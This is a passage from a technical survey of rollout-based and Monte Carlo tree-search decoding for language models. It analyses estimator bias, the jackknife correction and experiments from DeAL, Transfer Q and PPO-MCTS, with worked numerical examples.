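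*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) derives the same formula for an astronomical problem and treats the bias as negligible because the random error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N. This is reasonable for large samples. A relative error of 10%, for example, gives a bias of only 0.005 in the logarithm. With eight rollouts of B, the relative error is 54% and the formula gives a bias of −0.15, but the exact bias is −0.56. The formula assumes small errors, so it does not account for the 5.8% of cases without a success, each of which lowers the logarithm by 8.8.

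This bias affects the candidates with uneven rewards, which exponentiation is meant to help. A's estimate has no bias. A decoder that only compares Ŵ(A) with Ŵ(B) can ignore the bias, since taking the logarithm of both doesn't change their order. The bias matters when someone averages the logarithms or trains a prefix scorer to predict them.

Averaging the logarithms of single rollouts is worse. The logarithm of exp(r/β) is just r/β, so the average converges to V(s)/β. For B at β = 0.1, that is 3 instead of 8.8. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, this bias doesn't shrink with N. The decoder has to average the exponentiated rewards before taking the logarithm.

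To turn the weights p(a | s) · Ŵ(sa) into next-token probabilities p̂(a | s), the decoder divides each weight by the sum over all candidates. These probabilities are generally biased even though the numerator and denominator are both unbiased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Ji and colleagues prove in a lemma that the bias is of order 1/N by expanding the ratio in powers of the estimation errors. The first-order terms average to zero, and the second-order terms average to a quantity proportional to the errors' variances, which shrink as 1/N.

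If a decoder draws its token from p̂ and then discards the rollouts, this bias is the only error at that position. The decoder's overall chance of picking B is the average of p̂(B) over all the randomness in the step. So even if p̂(B) varies a lot between sets of rollouts, the decoder picks B exactly as often as it should, provided p̂(B) is right on average.

With eight rollouts, the decoder in the example picks B with an average probability of 0.918 instead of 0.978. Over ten such choices, its chance of picking B every time falls from 80% to 42%. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in their letter problem, if the value of every prefix ending in the letter a is too high by a fraction ε, the distance between the decoder's distribution and the target grows at least in proportion to ε√T, until the two barely overlap.

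### The jackknife correction

The lemma of Ji and colleagues suggests a way to remove most of the ratio bias without any new rollouts. The jackknife is an old statistical method that compares an estimate from all the data with estimates that each leave out one observation. With N rollouts for each candidate, it works as follows:

1. Compute p̂ for every candidate from all the rollouts.
2. Leave out the first rollout of every candidate and compute the probabilities again from the N − 1 that remain.
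3. Put the first rollouts back, leave out the second ones, and so on, until there are N leave-one-out estimates for each candidate.
4. Average these N estimates for each candidate.
5. Multiply the full estimate by N and subtract N − 1 times the average from step 4.

If the bias of p̂ is c/N + d/N², with c and d constant, the leave-one-out estimates have the same bias with N − 1 in place of N. Step 5 turns the first term into N · c/N − (N − 1) · c/(N − 1), which is zero. The second term becomes −d/(N(N − 1)), so the remaining bias is of order 1/N². Ji and colleagues prove this as a second lemma and conclude that reaching a bias of ε requires on the order of 1/√ε rollouts instead of 1/ε.

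These results give only rates, and the constants can be enormous. Ji and colleagues derive explicit bounds for the worst case, where all continuations are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their usual power of α = 4 and two tokens left to write, the bound on the uncorrected bias exceeds 10⁵⁴/N, which is too large to constrain a probability. They call this case unrealistic for trained models. The lemmas cover only the error from having few rollouts. Considering only K candidates, or cutting rollouts short, adds further bias that neither more rollouts nor the jackknife removes.

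The A/B example shows what can happen at realistic values of N.

| N | Chance that B has no success | Average p̂(B), uncorrected | Average p̂(B), jackknife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24% | 0.746 | 1.040 |
| 8 | 5.8% | 0.918 | 1.080 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| Exact value | | 0.978 | 0.978 |

The jackknife reduces the size of the bias from 0.23 to 0.06 with four rollouts, but increases it from 0.06 to 0.10 with eight, where the average "probability" is above 1. With 16 rollouts, the jackknife is still worse than no correction. Most of the bias here comes from runs that miss every success. The chance of such a run falls as 0.7ᴺ, where N is the number of rollouts, and the jackknife isn't designed to cancel bias that falls this way. By N = 32 such runs are very rare, and the jackknife has a smaller bias than no correction.

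*Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (2017) shows a related limit for functions of an estimated probability x. For −x log x, the worst-case bias after the jackknife is still of order 1/N. The function's curvature is infinite at zero, so an expansion in small errors fails there. The ratio in the example is smooth, but it curves almost as sharply. The estimate for B jumps from 0.007 with no success to 0.949 with one success in eight.

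### Negative weights and extra variance

Exactly one success in eight happens about one time in five, and it produces the strangest result. The full estimate for B is 0.949. Leaving out the success gives 0.007, leaving out any of the seven failures gives 0.955, and the average of the eight is 0.836. The jackknife estimate is

8 × 0.949 − 7 × 0.836 ≈ 1.74.

The estimates for the two tokens still sum to 1, so A gets −0.74, and any decoder would have to change these numbers before sampling from them.

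Ji and colleagues acknowledge that negative values are possible but argue that they should be rare, because one rollout would have to be unusually low for one token while the matching rollouts dominate for the other tokens. However, the example needs only the second condition, since A's rollouts are all identical. Ji and colleagues also saw no negative values in their experiments, but their decoder scores continuations by likelihood, which varies smoothly, so this finding may not carry over to a checker that returns 1 or 0.

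The suggested remedy is to redraw the rollouts that produced the negative values. In the example, this discards B's only success and, 70% of the time, replaces it with a failure. Setting negative values to zero and rescaling is simpler and would pick B with certainty here, but the guarantee of a 1/N² bias no longer applies.

The jackknife also adds variance, raising the standard deviation of the estimate for B from 0.23 to 0.40 with eight rollouts. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) describes the same tradeoff for the logarithm of an average, where a jackknife estimator introduced by Nowozin has less bias but more variance than the plain one. Extra variance alone doesn't harm a decoder that samples from p̂, for the reason given above, but it makes values outside the range from 0 to 1 more likely. The extra variance directly harms a decoder that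 picks the highest estimate.

Experimental results differ on how much the correction matters. When Ji and colleagues removed it from their power-sampling decoder, which used eight candidates with eight rollouts each, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points over three models and three benchmarks. Eight of the nine scores fell and one stayed the same, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But accuracy doesn't measure closeness to the target distribution. In the A/B example, the jackknife overshoots in favour of the better token, and a decoder could gain accuracy from this without sampling any closer to the target.

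*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the same ratio bias, and the same correction, in a gradient for training language models. The bias had no effect on the training curves there. Both results can be right because the size of the bias depends on how uneven the exponentiated scores are, which can differ greatly between a training method and a decoder.

### Do eight samples, or even one, suffice?

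Two experiments seem to show that a handful of samples is enough for an average of exponentiated rewards.

Wang and colleagues needed the logarithm of such an average for each training prompt. To choose the number of samples, they drew 32 importance-weighted responses from a stronger model for each of about 500 mathematics prompts. They treated the estimate from all 32 as the truth and compared it with estimates from random subsets. Going from two samples to eight cut the variance of the log-average by about 75% and the median relative error, which they call bias, by about 50%. Going from eight to 16 reduced the error by only about three more percentage points. They concluded that eight was the best compromise.

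Ordinary averaging would give roughly these figures for any fourfold increase in samples, whatever the starting point. A 1/N curve eventually flattens, so the bend near eight reflects the shape of the curve more than any special property of eight samples. The method also makes the larger subsets look more accurate than they are, since a subset of 16 already contains half of the responses it is compared with. If a prompt's success rate is 0.5%, there is an 85% chance that all 32 responses fail. Every subset then agrees with the full pool, and the measured error is close to zero even though the estimate is wrong. Such failures are less common with the stronger model, but a decoder that uses base-model rollouts doesn't have that advantage.

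Wang and colleagues also had an easier task than a decoder. They estimated one number per prompt and then trained a small network on the estimates, which smooths some of the noise across similar prompts. A decoder has to compare K candidates at every position and act on each comparison immediately.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) used a single continuation per state to train a prefix scorer for agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many steps. The ideal training label for each state is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over many continuations. With one continuation, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the label is that continuation's reward. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the agent scored about as well with labels from one trajectory (0.347 ± 0.015) as with labels from three (0.332 ± 0.005).

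But Hwang and colleagues chose the single trajectory by sampling three per SciWorld task and keeping the one with the highest reward, which they describe as using a hard maximum in place of the soft one. So the experiment compares two ways of combining several trajectories and doesn't measure how well one random rollout would do. They also trained at β = 1 with rewards between −1 and 1, where exponentiation makes much less difference than it does at β = 0.1.

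The scorer also learned from about 22,000 states, so it could average out errors in individual labels by pooling similar states. A decoder that relies on fresh rollouts has only the N continuations of each candidate. If all of B's continuations fail, the decoder has no other evidence that B was the better token.

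## Experiments: one-step lookahead decoders

The simplest rollout decoder looks one token ahead. It tries each candidate token, completes the text with a fixed policy, keeps the candidate whose completion scores best, and repeats this at the next position. Control theorists have used this method, the rollout algorithm, since the 1990s. Li and Bertsekas (2024) applied it to language models in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*. They wanted the most probable text of a given length, so they scored each completion by its likelihood under the model instead of by an outside reward. Their fixed policy is greedy decoding, which always appends the most probable token.

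### Why one step of lookahead helps

In a special case of an example from Li and Bertsekas, a model writes only 1s and 2s. After a 1, it writes another 1 with probability 0.55 and a 2 with probability 0.45. After a 2, it always writes a 1. If the text so far ends in a 1, greedy decoding adds ten more 1s, which have probability 0.55¹⁰ = 0.0025. The rollout algorithm also tries a 2 first and continues greedily from there, which gives 0.45 × 0.55⁸ = 0.0038. It therefore writes the 2 and makes the same choice after each later 1. The resulting alternating text has probability 0.45⁵ = 0.018 and is the most probable ten-symbol continuation.

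They prove that the rollout algorithm never does worse than its base policy. The same steps work for a finished-text reward. Let μ be the base policy, V_μ(s) its average reward from prefix s, and a* the token with the highest V_μ(sa). The rollout policy R writes a*, so

V_R(s) = V_R(sa*) ≥ V_μ(sa*) ≥ average of V_μ(sa) over μ's own choices = V_μ(s).

The first inequality is the claim applied to a prefix one token longer. The claim holds for finished texts, where the two values are equal, and so for every shorter prefix by backward induction. The second inequality holds because the best token's value is at least the average value across tokens.

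This guarantees a result at least as good as the base policy's, but that result may still be poor. In another of their examples, the best text begins with two unlikely tokens, after which every token is certain. If the two tokens each have probability 0.4, the text has probability 0.16. But after the first of them, greedy decoding picks a likelier token than the second, so one-step lookahead never evaluates the best text. It returns the greedy text, whose probability is 0.006 at length ten. Two-step lookahead finds the better text.

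The proof also needs exact values. If the base policy is greedy, one rollout gives the exact value, because the policy always continues a prefix in the same way. If the base policy samples its tokens, the estimates are noisy, and the decoder can do worse than the base policy. Suppose the base model picks token A 95% of the time and token B otherwise, and succeeds 55% of the time after A and 45% after B. Its overall success rate is 54.5%. A decoder that runs eight rollouts per token at this step and keeps the token with the higher average picks A only about 65% of the time, as calculated earlier. This lowers the success rate to about 51.5%, because the decoder ignores the base model's strong and correct preference for A and relies on noisy averages.

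Restricting the candidates can also make the decoder worse than the base model. Suppose the two most probable tokens each lead to success 10% of the time, and a third, with the remaining probability of 0.25, leads to success 90% of the time. The base model then succeeds 30% of the time, but a decoder that considers only the top two tokens has a 10% chance of success from this step. This can't happen with a greedy base policy, because the token it would choose is always among the candidates.

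Li and Bertsekas tested the algorithm on 50 random Markov chains with 100 states each, small enough to compute the most probable 100-step sequence exactly. Looking one to five steps ahead closed about 60% to 90% of the gap between greedy decoding and the optimum, measured by the average probability per step. Cutting the rollouts to ten steps made little difference, even though the guarantee no longer holds. They also report substantial gains over greedy decoding with a 124-million-parameter language model. The result on short rollouts probably depends on the score, because the likelihood of ten steps is already part of the final likelihood, whereas ten more tokens may not provide any information about whether the finished text will pass a checker.

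### Early decoders with greedy lookahead

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding*, used lookahead to write sentences that contain required words. Their score for a candidate token has three parts:

- the log-probability of the text so far;
- a bonus for a required phrase that the text has begun;
- a bonus for the highest probability that the model gives to a missing phrase at any position in a lookahead of fixed length.

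The third part uses each rollout efficiently. The decoder reads off how likely the missing word was at each position in the continuation, so a single continuation gives a graded score even if the word never appears, whereas a checker would return only 1 or 0. For example, if the sentence still needs the word "snow", "winter" can score higher than "summer" even when neither continuation mentions snow.

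Lu and colleagues compared four ways of generating the lookahead. The greedy version follows the most probable tokens, beam search keeps several highly probable continuations, sampling draws continuations at random, and a fourth version feeds the model a blend of tokens at each step. When there are several continuations, the decoder uses the best score instead of the average, so it estimates neither the mean value nor the exponential value.

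The decoders were tested on CommonGen, where each task is to write a sensible sentence containing a few given words. The natural comparison is with an earlier decoder from the same group, which handles the same constraints without lookahead. With a fine-tuned GPT-2, human raters gave the earlier decoder an overall score of 2.50, against 2.59 with greedy lookahead, 2.58 with sampled lookahead and 2.60 with beam lookahead. Using several continuations instead of one made almost no difference. Lookahead improved the quality of the sentences but barely changed the share of required words they contained, which was already 97.7%. With a GPT-2 that had not been fine-tuned for the task, greedy lookahead raised the score from 2.50 to 2.70. The other versions required too much computation to try there.

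Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, extended the idea to arbitrary rewards, including reward models. For each of the most probable next tokens, the decoder writes a greedy continuation y of fixed length and computes

log p(prefix plus token) + λ · r(y),

then keeps the token with the highest total. Apart from a constant shared by all candidates, this is the logarithm of p(a | s) · exp(r(y)/β) with λ = 1/β. DeAL therefore applies the next-token rule for the tilted target with one greedy rollout in place of the average, and takes the top token instead of sampling.

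On CommonGen, with ten candidates and 32 tokens of lookahead, the share of sentences with every required word rose from 0.62 to 0.80 for Falcon-7B-instruct, from 0.71 to 0.85 for MPT-7B-instruct and from 0.30 to 0.51 for Dolly-v2-3B. The baselines had the same instruction in their prompts but no lookahead. These sentences are short, so 32 tokens will usually reach the end and the checker will score finished text.

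In a second task, Falcon had to summarize news in at most ten words, and lookahead compared five candidates per position. When the prompt stated the limit, Falcon met it 16% of the time. Lookahead without that instruction raised this to 44%, but the share of factually faithful summaries fell from 79% to 48%. With both the instruction and lookahead, 73% of summaries met the limit and 72% were faithful. Lookahead can only choose among continuations that the model is likely to write, so a prompt that improves those continuations also improves the search.

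The experiments with reward models show how strongly the choice of reward matters:

| Method | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Safety prompt | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Beam search, then rerank by harmlessness | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
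| DeAL, both rewards | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On the HarmfulQ and HH-RLHF test prompts, each reward, used alone, improved the quality it measured but made the other worse than in the base model. Reranking finished beam-search responses with the same harmlessness reward had much less effect, which suggests that steering during generation reached responses that weren't in the beam. But beam search tends to produce near-copies, so this reranking is a weak stand-in for best-of-N sampling. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that lookahead slows decoding and leave the problem to future work.

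### Transfer Q: rollouts from an aligned model

For Transfer Q, Chakraborty and colleagues kept the one-step design in 2024 but had an aligned model write the text. In the basic version, that model's preference training targeted the same reward that guides the decoder. At each position, the decoder:

1. takes ten candidate tokens from the aligned model;
2. has the aligned model write one continuation of each;
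3. scores the ten finished responses with the reward model;
4. draws the next token with probability proportional to π(a | s) · exp(r/α), where π is the aligned model and α is a second temperature, set to 1.

(The pseudocode describes the ten tokens both as the top ten and as samples from π. The formula in step 4 suits the top ten. For sampled candidates, the factor π(a | s) would count the model's preference a second time.)

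The experiments covered six combinations of models and data, all with language models of about 7 billion parameters. Most of the aligned models came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In three of the combinations, GPT-4 also rated pairs of responses to 300 prompts for relevance, accuracy and insight. The last three columns give the percentage of prompts on which Transfer Q won or tied.

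| Prompts | Base model, then aligned model | Aligned model alone | ARGS on aligned model | Approximate controlled decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B | 70.7 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia-6.9B, Pythia-6.9B with DPO | 77.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| Berkeley Nectar | OpenChat 3.5-7B, Starling-7B | 70.0 | 74.0 | 67.3 |

With 300 prompts, the sampling error is about ±5 percentage points. The rates count ties as successes, so ties raise the break-even point above 50%, but it would reach 67% only if about a third of the comparisons were ties.

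The last column gives the main comparison, which is hard to interpret. Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, normally relies on a trained prefix scorer. Chakraborty and colleagues had no access to its code and compared against an approximate version without the trained scorer. They do not explain in the main text or the appendix how that version scored prefixes. It may have used rollouts from the base model, in which case the comparison tests which model should write the rollouts. Or it may have applied the reward model to unfinished text, in which case the comparison mostly tests whether to use rollouts at all.

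ARGS gives a clearer comparison because it applies the reward model directly to unfinished text and here ran on the same aligned model. Transfer Q's advantage of 68% to 74% is therefore decent evidence that finishing the text before scoring it helps.

Chakraborty and colleagues' other main result is that Transfer Q's average reward was up to 1.45 times that of the approximate controlled decoding. Such ratios mean little for a reward model trained on pairs, because the training determines only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model equally good but bring the ratio close to 1. In their charts, they rescale the rewards so that the base model is at 0 and Transfer Q is at 1. If the ratio refers to that scale, controlled decoding achieved about 69% of Transfer Q's gain over the base model, but the scale doesn't show how large that gain was.

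### What these experiments leave open

Average reward is also a generous measure for a decoder that selects tokens by that same reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them? (2025)* separates the true reward, such as agreement with human preference, from the reward model that guides the decoder, and judges success by the true one. GPT-4's ratings are a partial check of this sort. One of the printed examples shows why a check is necessary. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, Transfer Q explains that each term is three times the last, which already fails at 14. (The controlled-decoding response is wrong too.)

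How different types of methods rank can depend on the judge. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a best-of-N decoder beat the fine-tuned model SafeDPO on helpfulness when a reward model scored the responses. But when GPT-4o-mini judged responses to the same 1,024 prompts, the fine-tuned models did better than the decoding methods.

Chakraborty and colleagues varied only two settings, the number of candidate tokens and α, and measured only the diversity and coherence of the text. Ten candidates and α = 1 scored best on both. They did not vary the number or length of the rollouts, and they give no running times, so we can't tell from the experiments whether one rollout for each of ten tokens uses computation better than five rollouts for each of two. They also treat best-of-N sampling as an oracle, a level of reward that Transfer Q approaches but doesn't reach.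 This is an odd role for best-of-N, which needs no lookahead, and it makes a comparison at equal computation more important.

In a later test by Xu and colleagues on HH-RLHF prompts, Transfer Q beat a DPO model only 31% of the time and lost 64% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported a win or tie in 77% of comparisons with a DPO model on the same dataset. Xu and colleagues stopped each rollout after 20 tokens to save computation, so their reward model was still scoring unfinished text. They also describe the method as drawing its responses from the base model. If their test did this, it omitted the main idea of Transfer Q, which is to draw responses from the aligned model.

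The test still gives some evidence about short rollouts. ARGS, which uses no rollouts, won 24% of its comparisons with the DPO model, so Transfer Q's 20 tokens of lookahead gained about seven points. ARGS and Transfer Q did equally badly against GenARM, the trained prefix scorer of Xu and colleagues, and Transfer Q took about 18 times as long as GenARM. Rollouts that are too short for the reward model to score them reliably take nearly as much effort to set up as full ones and lose most of the benefit.

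### Which model should write the rollouts?

Chakraborty and colleagues chose an aligned model to generate continuations because base-model continuations can undervalue a prefix that a better model would continue well. By Zhang's theorem, this problem affects the mean value but not the exponential value, so averaging exp(r/β) over base-model continuations would also address their concern.

With one rollout per candidate, the two averages are equal, because exponentiating the average of one reward gives the same number as averaging one exponentiated reward. A version of Transfer Q that used the base model throughout, with α = β, would use unbiased estimates of W as its weights. Its weakness would be the noise in those estimates rather than the choice of model.

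Chakraborty and colleagues formally define the optimal value as the highest average reward that any policy could earn from the prefix, with no penalty for leaving the base model. This definition doesn't help their case. Most early prefixes have some continuation that earns a nearly perfect reward, even if it has to retract a bad start and begin again, so exact optimal values would barely separate the candidates. Averages over an aligned model's continuations are more useful than the optimal values they are meant to approximate.

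The stronger argument for an aligned model is that its rollouts succeed more often. In the Background's example with β = 0.5, the base model succeeds 20% of the time after A and 60% after B. A model that matched the tilted target exactly would succeed 65% and 92% of the time. When successes are rare, this could save many rollouts.

A model that matched the target exactly would need no rollouts, because its next-token probabilities would already be q(a | s) and could be sampled directly. Dividing them by the base model's probabilities would give W(sa)/W(s), the quantity that rollouts estimate, in one pass through each model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding (2025)* describes emulated fine-tuning, which uses this ratio between an aligned model and its reference model to steer a third model. Rollouts from an aligned model can therefore help only to the extent that its training fell short of the target,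 or that the user wants a different target.

### Does Transfer Q count the reward twice?

In the theory of Chakraborty and colleagues, the aligned model is the tilted target, with probabilities proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The decoder then multiplies its token probabilities by exp(r/α), so the reward enters twice.

In the Background's example, the base model gives B a probability of 0.30, and the tilted target gives it 0.48. Applying Transfer Q's rule to that target with exact averages raises B's probability to 0.54 when α = 1 and to 0.61 when α = 0.5.

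If the decoder averaged exp(r/α) over many aligned-model rollouts, the result would be easy to describe. It would sample from p(y) · exp(r(y)/β + r(y)/α), which is the ordinary tilted target at a lower temperature β′, where

1/β′ = 1/β + 1/α.

With β = 0.5 and α = 1, β′ is one third, and B gets 0.53. Counting the reward twice therefore has much the same effect as a stronger tilt. That isn't a mistake if the user wants a stronger tilt, but it complicates the comparison with the aligned model alone. Some of Transfer Q's advantage may come from the stronger tilt, which training with a smaller β could also produce. A fair test would compare the methods at the same divergence from the base model, but Chakraborty and colleagues plot this divergence for only one of their six combinations.

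Their own theorem makes the problem look worse than it is. It bounds the divergence from the base model by

(1/β + T/α) · r_max,

where rewards lie between 0 and r_max. For 128 tokens, with β = 0.5, α = 1 and r_max = 1, the bound is 130. The T appears because the formula for a whole response contains a factor exp(value/α) for every token, and the proof drops the constants that normalise the probabilities at each step. Those constants cancel most of the factors. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the constant at prefix s is at least V(s)/α, where V is the aligned model's mean value. The factors and constants together then contribute at most the sum of the changes in V from one token to the next, divided by α, and that sum is just r(y) minus the value at the prompt. With exact values, the bound becomes

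(1/β + 1/α) · r_max,

or 3 in the same case. The reward counts about twice, not once per token.

The theorem also includes a version of the policy-improvement result. With exact values, Transfer Q's average reward exceeds the aligned model's by at least α times its divergence from that model, summed over all positions. This guarantee doesn't hold when the values are estimated from a single sampled rollout, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover sampling error.

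The experiments also include a model aligned to a different reward. The decoder then multiplies each reward by an importance weight, which is how many times as likely the continuation would be under a model aligned to the right reward. This is correct on average over many rollouts, but with only one rollout per candidate it can reverse the ranking. Suppose one candidate's rollout has a reward of −1 and a weight of 3, and another's has a reward of −2 and a weight of 0.2. The products are −3 and −0.4, so the worse response gets the higher score. Reward models often return negative numbers, so this can happen in practice. The weighted version still achieved the highest average reward, and the version without weights did noticeably worse.

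### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses several aligned models instead of choosing one for the rollouts. At each token, its decoder uses the model with the highest estimated long-term reward. The induction from the start of this section extends to show that a decoder that knows each model's exact value and always follows the best does at least as well as the best single model in the pool. *Collab* reports an average reward up to 1.56 times that of the previous best decoder and a GPT-4 win-or-tie rate of up to 71.89%. The cautions about reward ratios and ties apply here too.

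*Bounded Rationality for LLMs (2025)* reuses the Transfer Q estimate for several rewards at once. It maximises one, such as helpfulness, while keeping the others above set thresholds. This is a sensible response to the DeAL results, where optimising for one quality made another worse.

Other successors keep the reweighting rule but replace fresh rollouts with a prefix scorer, so they don't have to finish ten responses to choose one token. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding (2025)* refines its scorer over several rounds. In its pilot experiments, steering blocks of text balanced quality and speed better than steering single tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering (2026)* uses its scorer to re-rank candidates under the KL-regularised objective.

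## Experiments: tree search over unfinished text

One-step lookahead gives every candidate token the same number of rollouts and discards them after each choice. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from the Go program AlphaGo, keeps its results in a tree of prefixes and uses them to decide which prefix to examine next.

### How the search works

The root of the tree is the current prefix s, and each branch appends a token or a longer piece of text. For every prefix, the search stores a visit count n and a value Q. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, describe a version for language models. In outline, it repeats four steps:

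1. Selection. Starting at the root, move to the token a with the highest score Q(sa) + c · p(a | s) · √n(s) / (1 + n(sa)). Repeat from there until reaching a prefix that the search hasn't evaluated yet.
2. Expansion. Add the most probable next tokens after that prefix to the tree.
3. Evaluation. Estimate the value of the prefix, with a rollout or with a trained scorer.
4. Backup. Add the estimate to the stored average of this prefix and of every prefix above it, and raise their visit counts by one.

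Step 1 scores tokens with the PUCT rule. Its first term favours tokens that have done well so far. The second favours tokens that the model considers likely and the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them. After a fixed number of iterations, the decoder picks the most-visited token at the root, or samples one according to the visit counts. It then makes the new prefix the root and can reuse the part of the tree below it.

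### Two iterations by hand

In the Background's example, the base model writes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and its continuations succeed 20% of the time after A and 60% after B. Suppose that after A it writes C with probability 0.8 or D with probability 0.2, and that continuations succeed 10% of the time after C and 60% after D. The average after A is still 20%. The search uses c = 1 and one rollout per evaluation. The root starts with one visit, and unvisited tokens have Q = 0.

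In the first iteration, A scores 0.7 × √1/1 = 0.70 and B scores 0.30. The search evaluates A, and the rollout fails, so Q(A) is 0. A now has one visit and the root has two.

In the second iteration, A scores 0.7 × √2/2 = 0.49 and B scores 0.3 × √2/1 = 0.42, so the search selects A again. Below A, token C scores 0.8 and D scores 0.2, so the search evaluates AC. This time the rollout succeeds. Q(AC) becomes 1, and Q(A) becomes 0.5, the average of one failure and one success.

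That success was lucky, and it delays the discovery that B is better. A now scores 0.90 against 0.52 for B. Even if every later rollout through A fails, the search doesn't try B until the fifth iteration.

### What the stored averages estimate

The rollout from AC updated the values of both AC and A. Sharing results saves rollouts, but it changes what Q(A) estimates. As rollouts through D score higher than those through C, the search visits D more often. If 70 of 100 rollouts through A continue with D and 30 with C, Q(A) will be about 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, although the base model's mean value after A is 0.20.

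The higher number may be more useful, since the decoder can also choose D when it gets there. But Q(A) then estimates neither V nor W. It depends on how the search has divided its visits, which in turn depends on c and the number of iterations. The pull towards the base model's preferences also weakens as visits accumulate, because the second term of the PUCT score shrinks. A tree search with a larger budget therefore moves further from the base model, even if nothing else changes. In the tilted target, β fixes the strength of that pull.

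Choosing where to sample based on earlier results adds a smaller bias. Suppose a search tries B once and tries it again only if the first rollout succeeds. The average it stores for B is 0 with probability 0.4, 0.5 with probability 0.24 and 1 with probability 0.36. The expected value of that average is 0.48 instead of 0.60, because the search never samples B again after a first failure. The rollout counts from Hoeffding's inequality assume a fixed number of independent samples, so they don't apply directly to the averages in a search tree.

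### Scoring the new prefix without a rollout

Rollouts take a lot of computation in tree search because every iteration needs one. With 50 iterations per token and 200 tokens left to write, choosing the next token would require generating about 10,000 tokens. Most text decoders have therefore scored the unfinished text directly.

*Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives a different reason for avoiding rollouts, which is that they are likely to have high variance. Liu and colleagues leave rollouts out for efficiency, following PPL-MCTS, a 2021 decoder by Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak. They say PPL-MCTS used off-the-shelf text classifiers that weren't meant for partial text. None of these reasons is a measurement of how much worse rollouts would do.

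*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) scored text with a discriminator trained on both unfinished and complete sequences to estimate the probability that a person wrote them. During backup, the search stores the highest score found below each prefix instead of the average, on the grounds that the discriminator becomes more accurate as the text grows.

Storing the maximum makes sense for a scorer that always gives the same text the same score, but it would work badly with single rollouts and a checker. In the example above, Q(A) would have risen to 1 after the lucky success and stayed there no matter how many later rollouts failed.

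The experiments used the T5-small model to write questions and summaries. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a discriminator classified as human-written. One column uses the discriminator that guided the search, and the other uses a separately tuned discriminator that no decoder had access to.

| Decoder | Questions, guiding discriminator | Questions, separate discriminator | Summaries, separate discriminator |
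| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 15.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Rerank complete texts | 20.2 | 17.3 | 9.8 |
| Rerank partial texts at each step | 28.1 | 19.3 | 11.2 |
| Tree search | 33.5 | 20.6 | 11.8 |

On questions, tree search beat step-by-step reranking by 5.4 points on the discriminator it was optimising, but by only 1.3 points on the separate discriminator. Human raters scored the summaries on a five-point scale. Compared with beam search, tree search raised coherence from 3.1 to 3.5 and relevance from 3.2 to 3.6, but lowered factual consistency from 3.9 to 3.4.

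### PPO-MCTS: a value model left over from training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, trains one network, the policy, to write text and another, the value model, to predict the average reward that the policy will earn from a given prefix, after KL penalties. Developers usually discard the value model after training, but Liu and colleagues kept it and used it in place of rollouts in a decoder they call PPO-MCTS. The texts that the policy wrote during training served as the rollouts from which the value model learned to score prefixes.

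When new tokens started at Q = 0, the search behaved like greedy decoding, because the stored values of other tokens could be in the tens. For example, if A had a value of 20 and c were 1, B would need a second term above 20, which takes about 4,400 visits to the root, and they ran only 50 iterations per token. They fixed the problem by starting each new token at its parent's value.

The largest gains came from a task in which the model had to write a continuation with a chosen sentiment. The success rate rose from 52.4% to 86.7% for positive sentiment and from 65.3% to 91.1% for negative. On a toxicity task, the worst toxicity score per prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.188 to 0.124. Gains were small elsewhere, such as 0.4 percentage points on question answering.

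The best-of-N baseline looks surprisingly weak. Choosing the best of 50 responses gave 51.5% positive sentiment, slightly below the rate for a single sample. When a policy succeeds half the time, 50 samples should usually include many successes, so a judge that could recognise them would do far better. Liu and colleagues selected the response with the value model instead of the reward model, so the result suggests that this value model was poor at ranking finished texts. It doesn't show how the search compares with ordinary best-of-N sampling.

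Their tests on chatbot prompts separate the scorer from the search:

| Decoder | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| PPO policy alone | 1.718 |
| Tree search with the value model | 1.753 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 1.700 |
| One-step choice with the value model | 0.895 |

The search did slightly worse than no search when a reward model scored the partial text. The one-step lookahead decoder in the last row did much worse than the tree search, but it sampled among the top tokens by value alone. The next-token rule also multiplies by each token's probability under the model, and omitting that factor may explain much of the gap.

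PPO-MCTS is slow even without rollouts. Each iteration needs one pass through the policy and one through the value model, so 50 iterations make it roughly 100 times as slow as plain decoding, before any savings from reusing the tree.

### ReST-RL: is one step better than a full rollout?

Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, offer a proof that short rollouts are better. They work mainly on programming problems and treat each line of code as one step. In a short rollout, they sample only the next line, rather than the rest of the program, and apply a value model to the result.

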